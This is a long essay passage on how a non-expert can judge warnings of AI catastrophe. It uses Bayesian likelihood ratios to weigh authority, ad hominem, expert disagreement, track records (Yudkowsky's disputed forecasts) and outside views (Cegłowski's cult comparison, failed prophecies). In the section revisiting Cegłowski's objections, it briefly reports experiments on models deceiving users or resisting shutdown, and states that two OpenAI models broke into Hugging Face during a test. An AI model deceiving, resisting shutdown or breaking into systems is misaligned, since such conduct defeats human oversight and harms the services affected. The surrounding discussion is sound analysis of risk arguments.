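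At first the hearer knows only that respected people have not endorsed the warning. They can be silent about a good argument or a bad one, so the probability of silence has two parts:

$$P(\text{silence}|\text{real}) = 0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.56$$

$$P(\text{silence}|\text{not real}) = 0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.77$$

The likelihood ratio is 0.56 divided by 0.77, or 0.73, which lowers the risk from 1% to about 0.73%. Respected people's silence is only weak evidence against the risk, because they often say nothing about good arguments too.

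Then the hearer reads the argument and can tell for certain that it is good. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.1, or 8, so the odds become 8 to 99, a probability of about 7.5%. Respected people endorse half of all good arguments whether or not the risk is real, so their endorsement provides no further evidence. The hearer should end up at 7.5% whether the argument came from a Nobel laureate or a stranger.

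Real hearers make mistakes, though. Suppose this one finds 90% of good arguments convincing, but also 60% of bad ones, and isn't influenced by who endorses them. For a good argument, the probability that the hearer is convinced and respected people are silent is 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45. For a bad argument it is 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48. Therefore:

$$P(\text{convinced, silence}|\text{real}) = 0.8 \times 0.45 + 0.2 \times 0.48 = 0.456$$

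$$P(\text{convinced, silence}|\text{not real}) = 0.1 \times 0.45 + 0.9 \times 0.48 = 0.477$$

The ratio is 0.96, and the risk comes to about 0.96%. If respected people do endorse the warning, 0.45 stays the same for a good argument, but the figure for a bad one drops to 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.12:

$$P(\text{convinced, endorsement}|\text{real}) = 0.8 \times 0.45 + 0.2 \times 0.12 = 0.384$$

$$P(\text{convinced, endorsement}|\text{not real}) = 0.1 \times 0.45 + 0.9 \times 0.12 = 0.153$$

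The ratio is now 2.5, and the risk comes to about 2.5%.

| What the hearer knows | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | 1% |
| Respected people are silent | 0.73 | 0.73% |
| Respected people endorse the warning | 1.9 | 1.9% |
| The argument is certainly good, whoever endorses it | 8 | 7.5% |
| The argument is certainly bad, whoever endorses it | 0.22 | 0.22% |
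| The argument convinces a fallible hearer, and respected people are silent | 0.96 | 0.96% |
| The argument convinces a fallible hearer, and respected people endorse it | 2.5 | 2.5% |

The fallible hearer who is convinced by an argument that no respected person endorses ends up slightly below the original 1%. This is correct for a person who falls for most bad arguments, though it will seem absurd to someone who has just been convinced. People who are better at judging this kind of argument have less need to care who makes it. Someone who falls for only 10% of the bad ones would reach 3.1% without the endorsement and 5.5% with it.

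Yudkowsky's principle applies only if Arthur knows enough to follow the technical arguments, and people often misjudge their own ability. A reader who commented on the essay 17 years later thought that audiences in public debates usually don't know enough. Popular cranks are skilled speakers, and their audiences wrongly believe they can follow the arguments. Experts are often worse at explaining, and forget to make the points that would have refuted the crank.

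The example also counts against people who ignored AI risk because nobody respectable had endorsed the concern. The lack of endorsement lowered the hearer's estimate by about a quarter. Finding out for certain whether the argument was good would have multiplied the estimate by more than seven or lowered it by more than three quarters.

### What a hearer can't get from the argument

Yudkowsky himself says that nobody can stop relying on authority completely. One reason is that good authorities are more likely to know of any evidence against a claim. Someone can check every reference in an essay on AI risk and never learn about an experiment its author hadn't heard of. A researcher at an AI company may also have seen tests of unreleased models. If that researcher is worried, outsiders can learn something from the worry that isn't in the published arguments.

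The economist Robin Hanson went further in a comment on the essay. He wrote that people rarely give a full technical case to an audience that can follow it, and that the arguments they present are often only a small part of what convinced them. In that case the chain from truth to argument to endorsement is incomplete, because the hearer never learns some of the speaker's reasons.

Speakers also choose which arguments to present. The fallible hearer in the example falls for 60% of bad arguments. If a campaigner has three unrelated bad arguments to try, the chance that at least one of them works is

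$$1 - 0.4^3 \approx 94\%$$

which is higher than the 90% chance that a single good argument works. Being convinced by this campaigner is no evidence for the claim. It therefore matters whether a speaker wanted to find out the truth or to win people over. Reading the best critic is also a good precaution, since the critic has chosen arguments for the opposite conclusion.

Finally, a hearer can't check some steps in an argument, because judging how strong they are may take an intuition that comes only with thirty years of experience. Yudkowsky would give slightly more credence to a statement about Bayesian probability from E. T. Jaynes, a physicist with fifty more years of experience, than to the same statement from himself. But when he found a small error in one of Jaynes's books, Jaynes's authority didn't matter, because anyone could check the algebra. Most arguments about AI catastrophe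 contain no algebra, and judging whether a training method is likely to leave a model with a goal its designers never intended depends partly on experience.

For global warming, Yudkowsky advised people not to apply his principle at all. So many observations bear on the question that a layperson who tries to check them will do even worse than one who tries to choose the right authority. AI risk seems to be an intermediate case. The main argument fits on a page, and an attentive reader can tell that it isn't silly. But whether the probability is 1% or 50% depends on how likely each step is, and there most readers need help. (Some people go further and distrust their own sense of being convinced as a general policy.)

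### Attacking the speaker

An ad hominem argument attacks a claim by criticising the person who makes it. Psychologists who analyse arguments with Bayes' rule think this is sometimes reasonable, though textbooks often list it as a fallacy. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, point out that advice about a medical treatment should count for more from a doctor than from an anonymous blog. In their model, what a source reports depends on both whether the claim is true and whether the source is reliable. The model predicts that the strength of the message and the reliability of its source multiply each other's effect, and the researchers found this pattern in two experiments.

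Trust in the source matters much more when the message is strong than when it is weak, as an example with invented numbers shows. A reliable source reports strong evidence with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false, and weak evidence with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. An unreliable source gives the same report half the time, whether or not the claim is true. If the hearer is 90% sure that the source is reliable, the strong report has a likelihood ratio of about 6 and the weak one a ratio of about 1.4. If the hearer is only 10% sure, the ratios are about 1.2 and 1.04.

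The model also limits how much an attack on the speaker should lower belief in a claim. Hahn and colleagues note that a claim from someone we believe to be a liar should make us think the opposite more likely, because a liar is more likely to make the claim when it is false. Someone who says things at random has a likelihood ratio of 1, so their word should not change our estimate. Eccentric people are rarely worse than random. If someone who warns of catastrophe turns out to be unreliable, the hearer should remove whatever support that person's word had given and return to the earlier estimate. To go lower, the hearer would need a reason to think that this person warns more often when there is no danger.

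A cruder attack is to reject an idea because a terrible person supported it. Harris, Hsu and Madsen (2012), in *Because Hitler did it! quantitative tests of Bayesian argumentation using ad hominem*, studied the best-known form of this attack. On a Bayesian analysis, Hitler's support counts against an idea only to the extent that he supported bad ideas more often than good ones. His fondness for dogs is hardly evidence against them, because millions of decent people like dogs too. Across three experiments, people's ratings of how convincing such arguments were came close to what Bayes' rule prescribed. The researchers calculated what the rule prescribed from probabilities the participants had stated in two of the experiments, and from frequencies they had given the participants in the third.

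*Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem* reports another experiment, which tested the rival theory that such attacks are wrong when they break the rules of fair discussion. That theory couldn't explain the results. People were extremely sensitive to whether an attack was relevant to the truth of the claim, and according to the paper, jurors probably couldn't ignore this in a courtroom. So people seem able to tell a relevant attack from an irrelevant one, at least in short written examples. They might reject the objection that AI researchers at a certain company live in group houses if someone stated it plainly, so it probably does more harm as an unspoken impression.

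People also judge a speaker by the message. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, found that people who hear an unexpected claim spontaneously lower their opinion of the source's reliability, and that they give less weight to a message when the source seems less reliable. Both adjustments are sensible. For example, a stranger who says there is a tiger in the supermarket is more likely to be confused than one who says there is a queue.

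Judging a speaker by the disputed claim risks counting the claim's strangeness twice. Someone who starts with a 1% estimate of AI catastrophe has already allowed for how strange it sounds. If they conclude from the claim alone that the speaker is a crank, and then treat "only cranks believe this" as further evidence, their estimate falls below 1% although they have learned nothing new. A judgement of the speaker is independent evidence only if it rests on something other than the claim, such as how often the speaker has been right on questions that have since been answered.

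### Why the first believers are often odd

Early work on a neglected risk brings no salary or status, and people may lose friends over it. Those who do it anyway tend to care little about seeming strange and to enjoy following a long argument to an unpopular conclusion. If the risk is imaginary, its first believers will also be odd, since some people readily believe strange things. So a journalist who visits the early believers will find unusual people whether or not the risk is real.

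The oddness of a risk's first believers is therefore only weak evidence against it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the first believers are odd in 80% of cases in which a neglected risk is real and in 90% of cases in which it is not. The likelihood ratio is 0.89, so a hearer who gave the risk a 1% chance of being real should lower that to 0.9%. Even if the first believers were odd in only 50% of cases in which the risk is real, the hearer should lower it only to 0.56%.

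The oddness of a movement's supporters counts more against it as time passes. If a risk is real and the argument for it is good, some conventional people should eventually accept it, so attracting only eccentrics after twenty years of public argument is evidence against the movement. This happened to many bad theories, but not to the worry about AI, whose supporters by 2023 included Hinton and the heads of the main AI companies. Critics can no longer say that only eccentrics are worried, though these people's support may be weak evidence for other reasons.

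The strangeness of the early believers does affect how much their belief counts as evidence. Yudkowsky's essay describes two dice, where knowing one doesn't help us predict the other until we learn their sum. If the sum is 7 and one die shows 6, the other must show 1. Similarly, either a strong argument or a readiness to believe strange things could explain why someone became convinced early. Once we learn that a believer accepts strange ideas easily, we have less reason to infer that the argument was strong. That is a good reason to give the believer's word less weight, but it has no bearing on an argument we can judge for ourselves.

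Being early also deserves less credit than admirers sometimes give it. Someone can be the first to believe something true because they saw the evidence before anyone else, or because they were overconfident and believed it before the evidence supported it. People who were early and turn out to be right about a danger may still be poor judges of its size.

### A novice and two experts

Most people who wonder about AI risk find credentialed experts on both sides. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice who can't become an expert in time can reasonably choose between two rival experts. He considers five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the two (including their credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

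Novices struggle with the arguments because much of what experts say is esoteric, Goldman's word for statements whose truth the novice can't check. But if one expert answers everything the other says, and the other repeatedly leaves objections unanswered, a novice can infer that the first probably knows more, even without knowing whether the answers are right. Goldman calls this indirect justification. He is more wary of quick, smooth replies, which may show that an expert has already thought about an objection, or only that a coach has prepared them well. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's warning that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people pay high prices for it, as they do for expert witnesses in court.

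Gowers's first objections to AI risk did poorly on this test because they had standard answers. The concerned experts and sceptics of 2023 could each summarize the other side's arguments, so a novice listening to them would have found it harder to choose between them.

Counting heads is tempting, and Goldman shows when it fails. If two experts X and Y both believe claim H, the likelihood ratio for their agreement is

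$$\frac{P(X|H)}{P(X|\text{not }H)} \times \frac{P(Y|X, H)}{P(Y|X, \text{not }H)}$$

where X and Y stand for the experts' beliefs. The second fraction compares how likely Y is to agree with X when the claim is true and when it is false. If Y is a slavish follower of X, both probabilities are 1 and the fraction is 1, so Y's agreement adds nothing. The same is true if Y follows X only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as the percentage doesn't depend on whether X is right. Goldman's example is a guru with blind followers, who together count as one opinion.

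Y's agreement does add evidence if Y would sometimes have caught X's mistake. Suppose Y reads X's case critically and agrees 80% of the time when it is right and 40% when it is wrong. Then the fraction is 80/40, or 2, and learning that Y agrees doubles the odds. Hundreds of people repeat Yudkowsky's warning, or LeCun's dismissal, and how much their agreement adds depends on how many of them would have noticed if it was wrong.

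David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that going by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea, but he argues that Goldman's principle about followers isn't true in general and that its proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. A follower could add evidence by choosing whom to follow. If people tend to desert gurus who make false predictions, the size of a guru's following is some evidence of the guru's reliability, even if none of the followers has an independent opinion on the question. It is doubtful that this helps with AI, because nobody has yet been able to desert a leader over a failed forecast of extinction or a failed promise of safety.

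Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. A statement that only experts can assess today may be easy for anyone to check later. He imagines an astronomer who predicts an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. Few people can check the calculation now, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day can see whether the eclipse happens. A novice who knows no astronomy can still conclude that someone has expertise in it after seeing them make such predictions correctly many times. Novices can then extend some trust to people whom the proven experts have trained or recommended.

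Track records are a poor way to choose experts on AI risk. A prediction of extinction can't be confirmed in time to help anyone choose, and in the 2022 forecasting tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions was almost unrelated to how worried they were.

### Which facts about a speaker tell us most

A fact about a speaker is useful if it would be more common among people who are right about the question than among people who are wrong. The most useful is the speaker's record of forecasts on similar questions, if it was collected fairly, because it measures accuracy directly and is harder to fake than anything else about the speaker.

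The next thing to consider is whether the speaker's skill is relevant to the claim. Hinton's work on neural networks makes him a good judge of whether they could surpass people, but it helps him less in judging whether governments would react in time. A superforecaster or a historian may know more about how governments react, but less about neural networks.

A speaker's willingness to admit errors is also a useful sign, because someone who says what they got wrong and what they changed afterwards is less likely to repeat the mistake. But a speaker can admit small errors to win trust for a large claim. An admission counts most when it is specific and concerns the same kind of judgement as the current warning.

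A listener can learn little from a speaker's manner. Confidence, fluency and a calm voice depend more on temperament and practice than on knowledge, and salespeople tend to have all three. A speaker may sound frightened simply because they believe the warning.

A listener learns least about the risk from how the speaker lives. The air purifiers and stored food in Grace's apartment suggest that she takes disasters seriously, which no one doubted. It would be hard to argue that people who store food are wrong about machine learning more often than people who don't. How someone lives matters when it affects how they form beliefs, for example if their employer and all their friends would drop them for changing their mind. People with conventional lives and jobs can be in that position too.

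### The dispute over Yudkowsky's record

In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was almost certain to die and could only hope to do so with dignity. The essay frightened many people who knew his reputation. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel replied that they should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. Garfinkel put his own probability of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits, which he still considered extremely high.

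Garfinkel's clearest example dates from 1999, when Yudkowsky was about 20. He expected that by 2010 there would be molecular nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom, and thought it would probably wipe out humanity unless superintelligence came first. In 2001 his institute predicted that its own AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". It also promoted a new programming language, Flare, as able to solve problems that no other language realistically could, but none of these predictions came true.

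Other examples are less clear. In a 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky expected a small team with little computing power to find a few deep insights and write an AI that would improve itself and very quickly transform the world. Progress since then has needed enormous computing power and data, as Hanson's side of the argument would suggest. But Garfinkel concedes that some of Yudkowsky's other views in that debate were more reasonable than Hanson's, and that Hanson had praised Cyc, an AI project that now looks like a dead end. We still don't know whether AI will at some point improve itself very suddenly.

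Garfinkel also thinks that Yudkowsky treated his arguments in the early 2010s as nearly decisive when they had important gaps, and that he later relied too much on "coherence arguments". These start from the theorem that an agent whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if it were maximizing a single measure of value. Critics have argued that this tells us very little about how real AI systems will behave. Finally, Garfinkel complains that he could find no public sign that Yudkowsky had taken these misses into account.

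Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he had disowned his early writing long before, and that the 2001 document had called its date "only a guess". He had also written ironically about the forecasts of "a certain teenaged futurist". On the disputed examples, he and other researchers still held the views in question, so nobody can reasonably blame him for not admitting an error he doesn't think he made.

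The choice of examples is a more serious problem. Garfinkel acknowledges that he picked them because they were bad, that a full review would make Yudkowsky look better, and that there was about a 50% chance he would want to correct something. Six misses can't show how often a person is wrong, just as a list of a surgeon's six worst operations can't show the death rate. To compare Yudkowsky with others, someone would have to choose everyone's predictions by the same fixed rule.

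An AI safety researcher who commented on the post thought that even a fair count would mislead. Many people have clean records because they never made a large claim, and anyone who contributes to a new field will have a mixed record. Yudkowsky had helped to invent the arguments that other researchers now assess. The researcher agreed that he tends to be overconfident, but thought others should discount his certainty and still give his general view a lot of weight. Garfinkel answered that whether someone is an unusually original thinker is a separate question from whether others should adopt his probabilities.

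The researcher illustrated the proposal with an organization whose work is useful only if Yudkowsky is right about certain key claims. Yudkowsky gives those claims 90% and everyone else gives them 10%. A funder could halve his figure to 45% because he is overconfident, and give him 30% of the weight:

$$0.3 \times 45\% + 0.7 \times 10\% = 20.5\%$$

The organization then looks about twice as valuable as it would to a funder who ignored him. The researcher considered this difference small compared with the other uncertainties in such decisions. Another commenter replied that the difference can be far larger. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, preventing extinction by a pandemic helps only in the remaining one case in 10,000. If the risk from AI is 50%, it helps in half the cases, so a funder who adopted this lower figure would value such work 5,000 times as much as a funder who adopted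 the higher one.

Garfinkel has the stronger argument about the numbers. The nanotechnology forecast closely resembles the current one, since both confidently predict near-term extinction from a new technology. An earlier warning about a danger that didn't arrive is evidence that the same person may warn again without a real danger, which moves the likelihood ratio of their next warning closer to 1. The shift should be modest, because this is a single case and the forecaster was 20. But a probability near 100% would need a strong track record to support it, and even his defenders don't claim that he is well calibrated.

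His critic is right about which ideas deserve attention. Yudkowsky worked on the problem for many years when almost nobody else did, and many of the researchers who now disagree with his estimate work on questions he raised. Garfinkel himself recommends reading Yudkowsky's arguments. A reader who can judge them doesn't need to consider his 1999 mistake about nanotechnology, because it doesn't affect whether they are sound.

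## Judging a warning by its resemblance to cults and failed prophecies

Garfinkel judged Yudkowsky by Yudkowsky's own past forecasts. Other sceptics look at how other people's predictions of the end of the world turned out. They take an outside view, which means judging a claim by how similar claims have turned out, whereas taking an inside view means judging it by its own argument and evidence. The two views can easily lead to different conclusions about AI, because a listener may find no flaw in the argument and still notice that the people making it resemble a religious movement.

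### Visitors in robes

In October 2016 the web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave a talk in Zagreb, which he published on his website, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence*. He asks the audience to imagine that strangers in funny robes come to the front door and say that a UFO will visit Earth in two years and humanity must prepare. You question them for an hour and end up completely convinced. But they wear beads, live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and everything in your experience points to a cult. Cegłowski thinks you should trust that experience even though their case seems irrefutable.

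He knew how unreliable that sense was. In his twenties he used to drive home at night through Vermont forests, listening to a radio host who interviewed conspiracy theorists. Sometimes he pulled over under a streetlight, sure that a UFO was about to abduct him.

It isn't closed-minded to turn away cult members who predict a UFO's arrival, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose the chance of a UFO arriving in the next two years is one in a billion, and you would find 90% of true stories as convincing as theirs but only 1% of false ones. The likelihood ratio is then 90, which raises the chance to about 1 in 11 million. The real ratio is probably lower, because cults with unconvincing stories don't grow, so the ones that reach your door will be persuasive whether or not they are right.

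The UFO matters more in this example than the robes. You should still refuse if the visitors wore suits, and you would go outside and look if people in robes told you that your roof was on fire. The comparison with AI therefore depends on whether an AI catastrophe is as improbable to begin with as the UFO. The AI warning has support that the UFO claim lacks, since Cegłowski himself sets out Bostrom's argument as six premises and finds the first few easy to accept: thinking minds exist, the brain is ordinary matter, and nothing in physics limits intelligence to the human level.

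### Learned helplessness

The talk relies on Scott Alexander's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). When he was young, Alexander read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history and claimed that Venus had been a comet. Velikovsky's arguments seemed obviously correct. Then Alexander read the rebuttals, which seemed devastating, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, which made him feel silly for having doubted Velikovsky. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, who all had seemingly overwhelming proof for theories that contradicted one another. For example, one traced the story of Noah's flood to the loss of Atlantis, and another to a shift in the Earth's orbit.

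Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and has since deferred to professors of archaeology. If someone gives him a good argument that the professors are wrong, he will agree that it makes sense but refuse to change his mind. In the version he reposted on Slate Star Codex, he explains that this follows from Bayes' rule. If a person finds false arguments as convincing as true ones, being convinced has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change their beliefs.

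He could also use the contradictory theories to measure his gullibility without becoming an expert. If a reader finds five books convincing and at most one of them can be right, at least four of the convincing books are false. Similarly, someone who finds Yudkowsky's case about AI overwhelming can read the best sceptic. If the sceptic's case seems equally overwhelming, they should stop relying on that feeling.

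They then need something else to rely on, such as expert opinion. Archaeologists reject Velikovsky almost unanimously, but AI researchers are divided. Someone who defers to them ends up near the 5% median of the 2023 survey, far from both Yudkowsky's near-certainty and zero. Learned helplessness is an equally good reason not to be moved to 99% by a clever essay or to zero by a clever rebuttal.

Alexander doesn't apply the policy to AI. He trusts his own reasoning except on notoriously deceptive subjects that he knows little about, and he has put the chance of extinction by AI at 20–25%. He also thinks the policy has a drawback. People who never learn to distrust arguments are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but only they can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. And a person who rejects whatever sounds weird will keep the beliefs of the people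 around them, good or bad, even in circles where it sounds weird to say that astrology doesn't work.

### The clown's arithmetic

In 2017 Yudkowsky's institute, by then called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* on its website. The response accepts that an idea's oddness is some evidence against it, but much weaker evidence once a listener understands the argument. It also proposes judging objections by whether they work better against false claims than against true ones.

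If one clown says that 2+2=4 and another says that 2+2=5, the objection "what you said implies that 0=1" works only against the second, because subtracting 2 twice from both sides of 2+2=5 gives 0=1. The objection "you are a clown" applies equally to both, so it can't help anyone tell which is right.

The test is sound, and amounts to asking for an objection's likelihood ratio. But the example is a little unfair to Cegłowski, because anyone can check that 2+2=4. Suppose the clown says that a forty-digit number is prime. Few listeners could check this by hand, and if clowns guess more often than mathematicians do, the costume is a reason to doubt the claim. So an outside view is more useful to people who can't check the argument, and on AI that includes most of Cegłowski's audience.

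MIRI also mentions Norman Borlaug, the plant breeder whose wheat many people credit with saving a billion lives. If Borlaug had predicted this, anyone relying on the outside view would have dismissed him along with everyone who was wrong, because almost nobody in history could truthfully say the same. But if a thousand people made such a claim and only Borlaug was right, dismissing all of them would be correct 999 times. The outside view gives the right starting odds, and it would be a mistake to stop there without looking at the wheat. MIRI's better point is that people can recover from missing every "first" when it is easy to try again, but not when one failure is final.

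Cegłowski's comparison with religion does badly on the clown test. In his telling, the AI has the attributes of God, the end is near, and the believers need money and can hope for immortality in four ways. The Social Science Research Council's *The AI Apocalypse* finds a similar pattern in stories about AI, in which tribulation leads to a threat to humanity's survival, then rescue, and finally utopia. Its secular examples include an approaching asteroid that scientists divert at the last second. Asteroids are real, and astronomers look for them, so a danger can fit the pattern and still exist. The resemblance still deserves some weight, because people probably repeat stories of this shape more often than the evidence warrants. This is a reason to doubt the promised utopia at least as much as the catastrophe.

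Several of Cegłowski's other complaints are about how the belief affects people. He says believers multiply tiny probabilities by trillions of future lives until no other problem seems worth working on, and admire one another for outlandish ideas. He also says some powerful people in Silicon Valley behave like the scheming machine they fear, and his favourite example is Altman. MIRI answers that nobody should set the nuclear security budget by the temperament of Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction. MIRI is right that people's temperament is no way to judge the size of a risk. But Cegłowski was also arguing that such people shouldn't be running things, and that complaint is more serious if the technology is dangerous.

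### The technical objections, ten years on

Cegłowski also offered eleven objections to the argument itself. AI progress has overtaken several of them.

Maciej Cegłowski argued that an AI would need a long childhood. Humans take years of contact with the world to become intelligent, so an AI might need people to look after it for decades. MIRI replied by comparing one doctor's experience with a health service's records. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 20 years has 100,000 consultations. Britain's National Health Service has about that many every 3.6 hours, so a system that learned from one year of its records would gain about 50,000 years of medical experience. Language models have since proved Cegłowski's argument wrong, because they learn in months from more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes.

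Cegłowski's objection from "actual AI" was half right. He noted that progress came from pouring huge amounts of data into fairly simple neural networks, which describes the following decade much better than Yudkowsky's picture of a small team with a few deep insights. But he inferred that such opaque networks could not take part in improving themselves, since the only way to make them better was to retrain them on more data. Companies do retrain them, but AI systems now help with that work, writing most of the leading companies' code and doing a growing share of their research.

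That also weakens the objection from brain surgery. A surgeon can't find the part of their own brain that is good at surgery, operate on it and repeat, but a model can help to build its successor instead of operating on itself. In the talk's caricature, a joke-telling robot improves itself over a weekend until humanity dies laughing. Nobody knows yet whether the real process can run away that quickly.

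He called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", meaning that it was fun to think about and impossible to test. MIRI conceded at the time that the difficulty of testing was a huge problem. Researchers can now test many of the steps that might lead to extinction, though not extinction itself. They run experiments on whether models deceive their users or resist shutdown, and the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test.

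In 2016, Cegłowski argued that Stephen Hawking, for all his intelligence, couldn't have talked a cat into a carrier, and that an AI on a server might be just as helpless with people. MIRI replied that an AI could hire someone online to catch the cat. Models now routinely use websites and write to people, so the lack of a body looks like a smaller obstacle than it did then.

Other objections by Cegłowski remain open. Complex minds may have complex motives, and an AI may be as unambitious as his brilliant roommate, who lay around playing World of Warcraft. His "argument from Slavic pessimism" has held up best. He said that people who can't build a secure webcam are unlikely to build a superintelligence whose values stay safe through thousands of redesigns. This is a good objection to plans to build one, but it gives little reason to worry less about AI.

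### Has every prophecy of doom failed?

The most common outside view of AI risk is that people have always predicted the end of the world and it has not ended. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* restates this as a forecasting argument that, because the base rate of human extinction is zero, any estimate of the threat from technology should start from zero.

It can't start from exactly zero, because Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds, and zero multiplied by anything is still zero. A forecaster who started there would have to ignore even a killer robot in the kitchen. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a simple way to get a small positive number. If something has not happened in *n* periods, its probability in the next one is

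$$\frac{1}{n+2}$$

Laplace's rule of succession gives an event that has not happened in *n* periods a probability of 1/(*n* + 2) of happening in the next one. Humans have existed for about 3,000 centuries, so the rule puts the probability of extinction in the next century at about 0.03%. They have lived with nuclear weapons for eight decades, so it puts the probability of extinction by nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, which is surely far too high. They have never lived with machines more capable than themselves, so *n* is 0 and the rule gives 50%. That figure reflects only the lack of a record and is not a serious estimate of the risk from AI.

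Readers commenting on another essay, *Formalizing the "AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous" argument*, pointed out that choosing a different reference class changes the answer just as much. Almost every species that has ever lived is extinct, including every other human species, and one reader thought another human species was usually the cause. Another reader replied that, judging by such classes, humanity still has thousands of years left, perhaps a million. This disagreement can continue indefinitely because nobody has a rule for deciding which class AI belongs to.

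Extinction prophecies are also hard to judge by their record. Nobody survives to record an extinction, so anyone who reads a list of these prophecies will find that all of them failed, however good the prophets were. The record is still some evidence, although some people dismiss it as worthless. A prisoner who faces ten marksmen and lives should suspect that they missed on purpose, even though he couldn't have observed the other outcome. Similarly, humanity's long survival is good evidence that volcanoes and asteroids rarely destroy a species like ours. It is weak evidence about AI because AI has existed for almost none of that time.

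Failed prophecies show that people often predict the end of the world when it isn't coming, so a warning is weak evidence of danger. But a false warning about one danger doesn't make another less likely. In 2024, Alexander criticized in Astral Codex Ten a popular argument that people once worried about coffee and coffee was fine, so AI will be fine too. He compared this to reasoning that because someone was once wrong to think halibut weren't fish, AI must be a kind of fish.

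He tried hard to find a better argument behind it. Perhaps the coffee story is meant to remind people of many other needless panics. But people also worried too little about tobacco and about lead in petrol, so somebody would have to count both kinds of mistake, and nobody has. One example tells us even less if the speaker went looking for it. Alexander then noticed that his own side does the same. Stuart Russell likes to point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy less than a day before Szilard thought of the chain reaction, which shows only that experts are sometimes wrong about what is impossible. (The coffee example is also a bad one. Kings feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and revolutionaries did organize in them.)

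Readers of Astral Codex Ten suggested that people overcount false alarms. When experts warn of a disaster and people prevent it, as with the damage to the ozone layer, many later remember the warning as a false alarm.

Forecasts about AI form another reference class. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) notes that AI researchers have made bold predictions since the field's early days. For decades most of these predictions did not come true, and anyone who discounted them was usually right. In the 2022 tournament, the same habit led superforecasters to badly underestimate how fast AI would improve.

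### What "ridiculous" could mean

*Formalizing the "AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous" argument* tries to turn the gut feeling that AI risk is ridiculous into several separate arguments. Its author finds the case for AI risk at least as strong as these arguments, but thinks the feeling deserves serious study. In the essay, Bob is sceptical about AI risk and Alice is worried about it.

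Bob's first argument is that people have produced more and more of what they want for 12,000 years, through wars and plagues, and extinction would break the trend. This looks like strong evidence until one sees the curve. World output has grown roughly like

$$\frac{C}{(2047-t)^a}$$

where *t* is the year and *C* and *a* are positive constants. The curve gets steeper as 2047 approaches, and in that year the denominator is zero and output is infinite. Since that can't happen, the trend itself has to break within about twenty years. The author admits this in a footnote. The curve also measures production, which could in principle continue without people.

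Bob's second argument is that clever theories often fail in ways nobody expected. The author applied this to Yudkowsky's model, which by the author's reckoning would make catastrophe about 99% likely, and arrived at 60%: a 20% chance that the model is right, plus a 40% chance that it is wrong but AI causes a catastrophe for some other reason. Bob could agree about the 20% and think that if the model is wrong the danger is only 0.1%. His estimate would be

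$$0.2 \times 0.99 + 0.8 \times 0.001 \approx 20\%$$

To get below 1%, Bob has to give the model itself a probability of about 1% or less. The fact that theories often fail doesn't justify a probability that low, because theories like this one would have to fail at least 99 times in 100.

According to the essay's third argument, it could be sensible to distrust an idea from science fiction, because Bob never hears of most bad ideas unless a film or novel has used them. Suppose there are 20 good ideas and 80 bad ones, and half of each appear in science fiction. Bob hears of all the good ideas and all those in science fiction, but only 4 of the other 40 bad ones. Of the ideas he knows from science fiction, 10 out of 50 are good, compared with 10 out of 14 of the others he knows. So a science-fiction origin counts against an idea Bob has heard of, even though it is unrelated to quality among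 ideas in general. This reasoning holds only if he heard of the idea because of science fiction. If he heard of it from computer scientists who would have raised it anyway, its appearance in films is not evidence about its quality.

Bob also has reason to discount Alice's word, because she gains from his agreement and because most of the discussion takes place online, where bad news spreads best. Neither reason affects whether her argument is sound.

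### The rock that is nearly always right

In Astral Codex Ten's *Heuristics That Almost Always Work*, Alexander describes a security guard who hears noises at night. It is always the wind, so he stops checking. He is right 99.9% of the time, but his employer could replace him with a rock with "there are no robbers" written on it.

The essay's longest story is about a volcano that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. The queen of the island employs experts to watch it. Some of them study the lava and sometimes raise a false alarm, for which she punishes them. Others secretly consult a rock that says the volcano is not erupting. They are confident and nearly always right, so she promotes them. After 500 years only the rock's followers are left, and then the volcano erupts. By then the chance of at least one eruption was

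$$1 - 0.999^{500} \approx 39\%$$

so nobody should have been very surprised.

Alexander worries mainly about mistaking a shared rule of thumb for independent evidence. Suppose you think there is a 99.9% chance that a new technology won't destroy the world, because such things almost never happen. You ask ten experts, they all agree, and you raise your figure to 99.999%. If they were using the same rule of thumb, you learned nothing from them and should have stayed at 99.9%.

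*Facing AI extinction* (2023), an AI researcher's article in New Scientist, describes something similar. The researcher knew the arguments for extinction risk before entering the field, but assumed that experts had good reasons not to worry. After ten years, the researcher thought the main reasons were cultural and historical. Several waves of hype had ended badly, and by 2012 most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded. When outsiders raised the question, researchers called them ignorant and dismissed the worry as science fiction, though many researchers didn't know the arguments either. This is one person's impression, but it fits Field's survey, where most respondents were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence.

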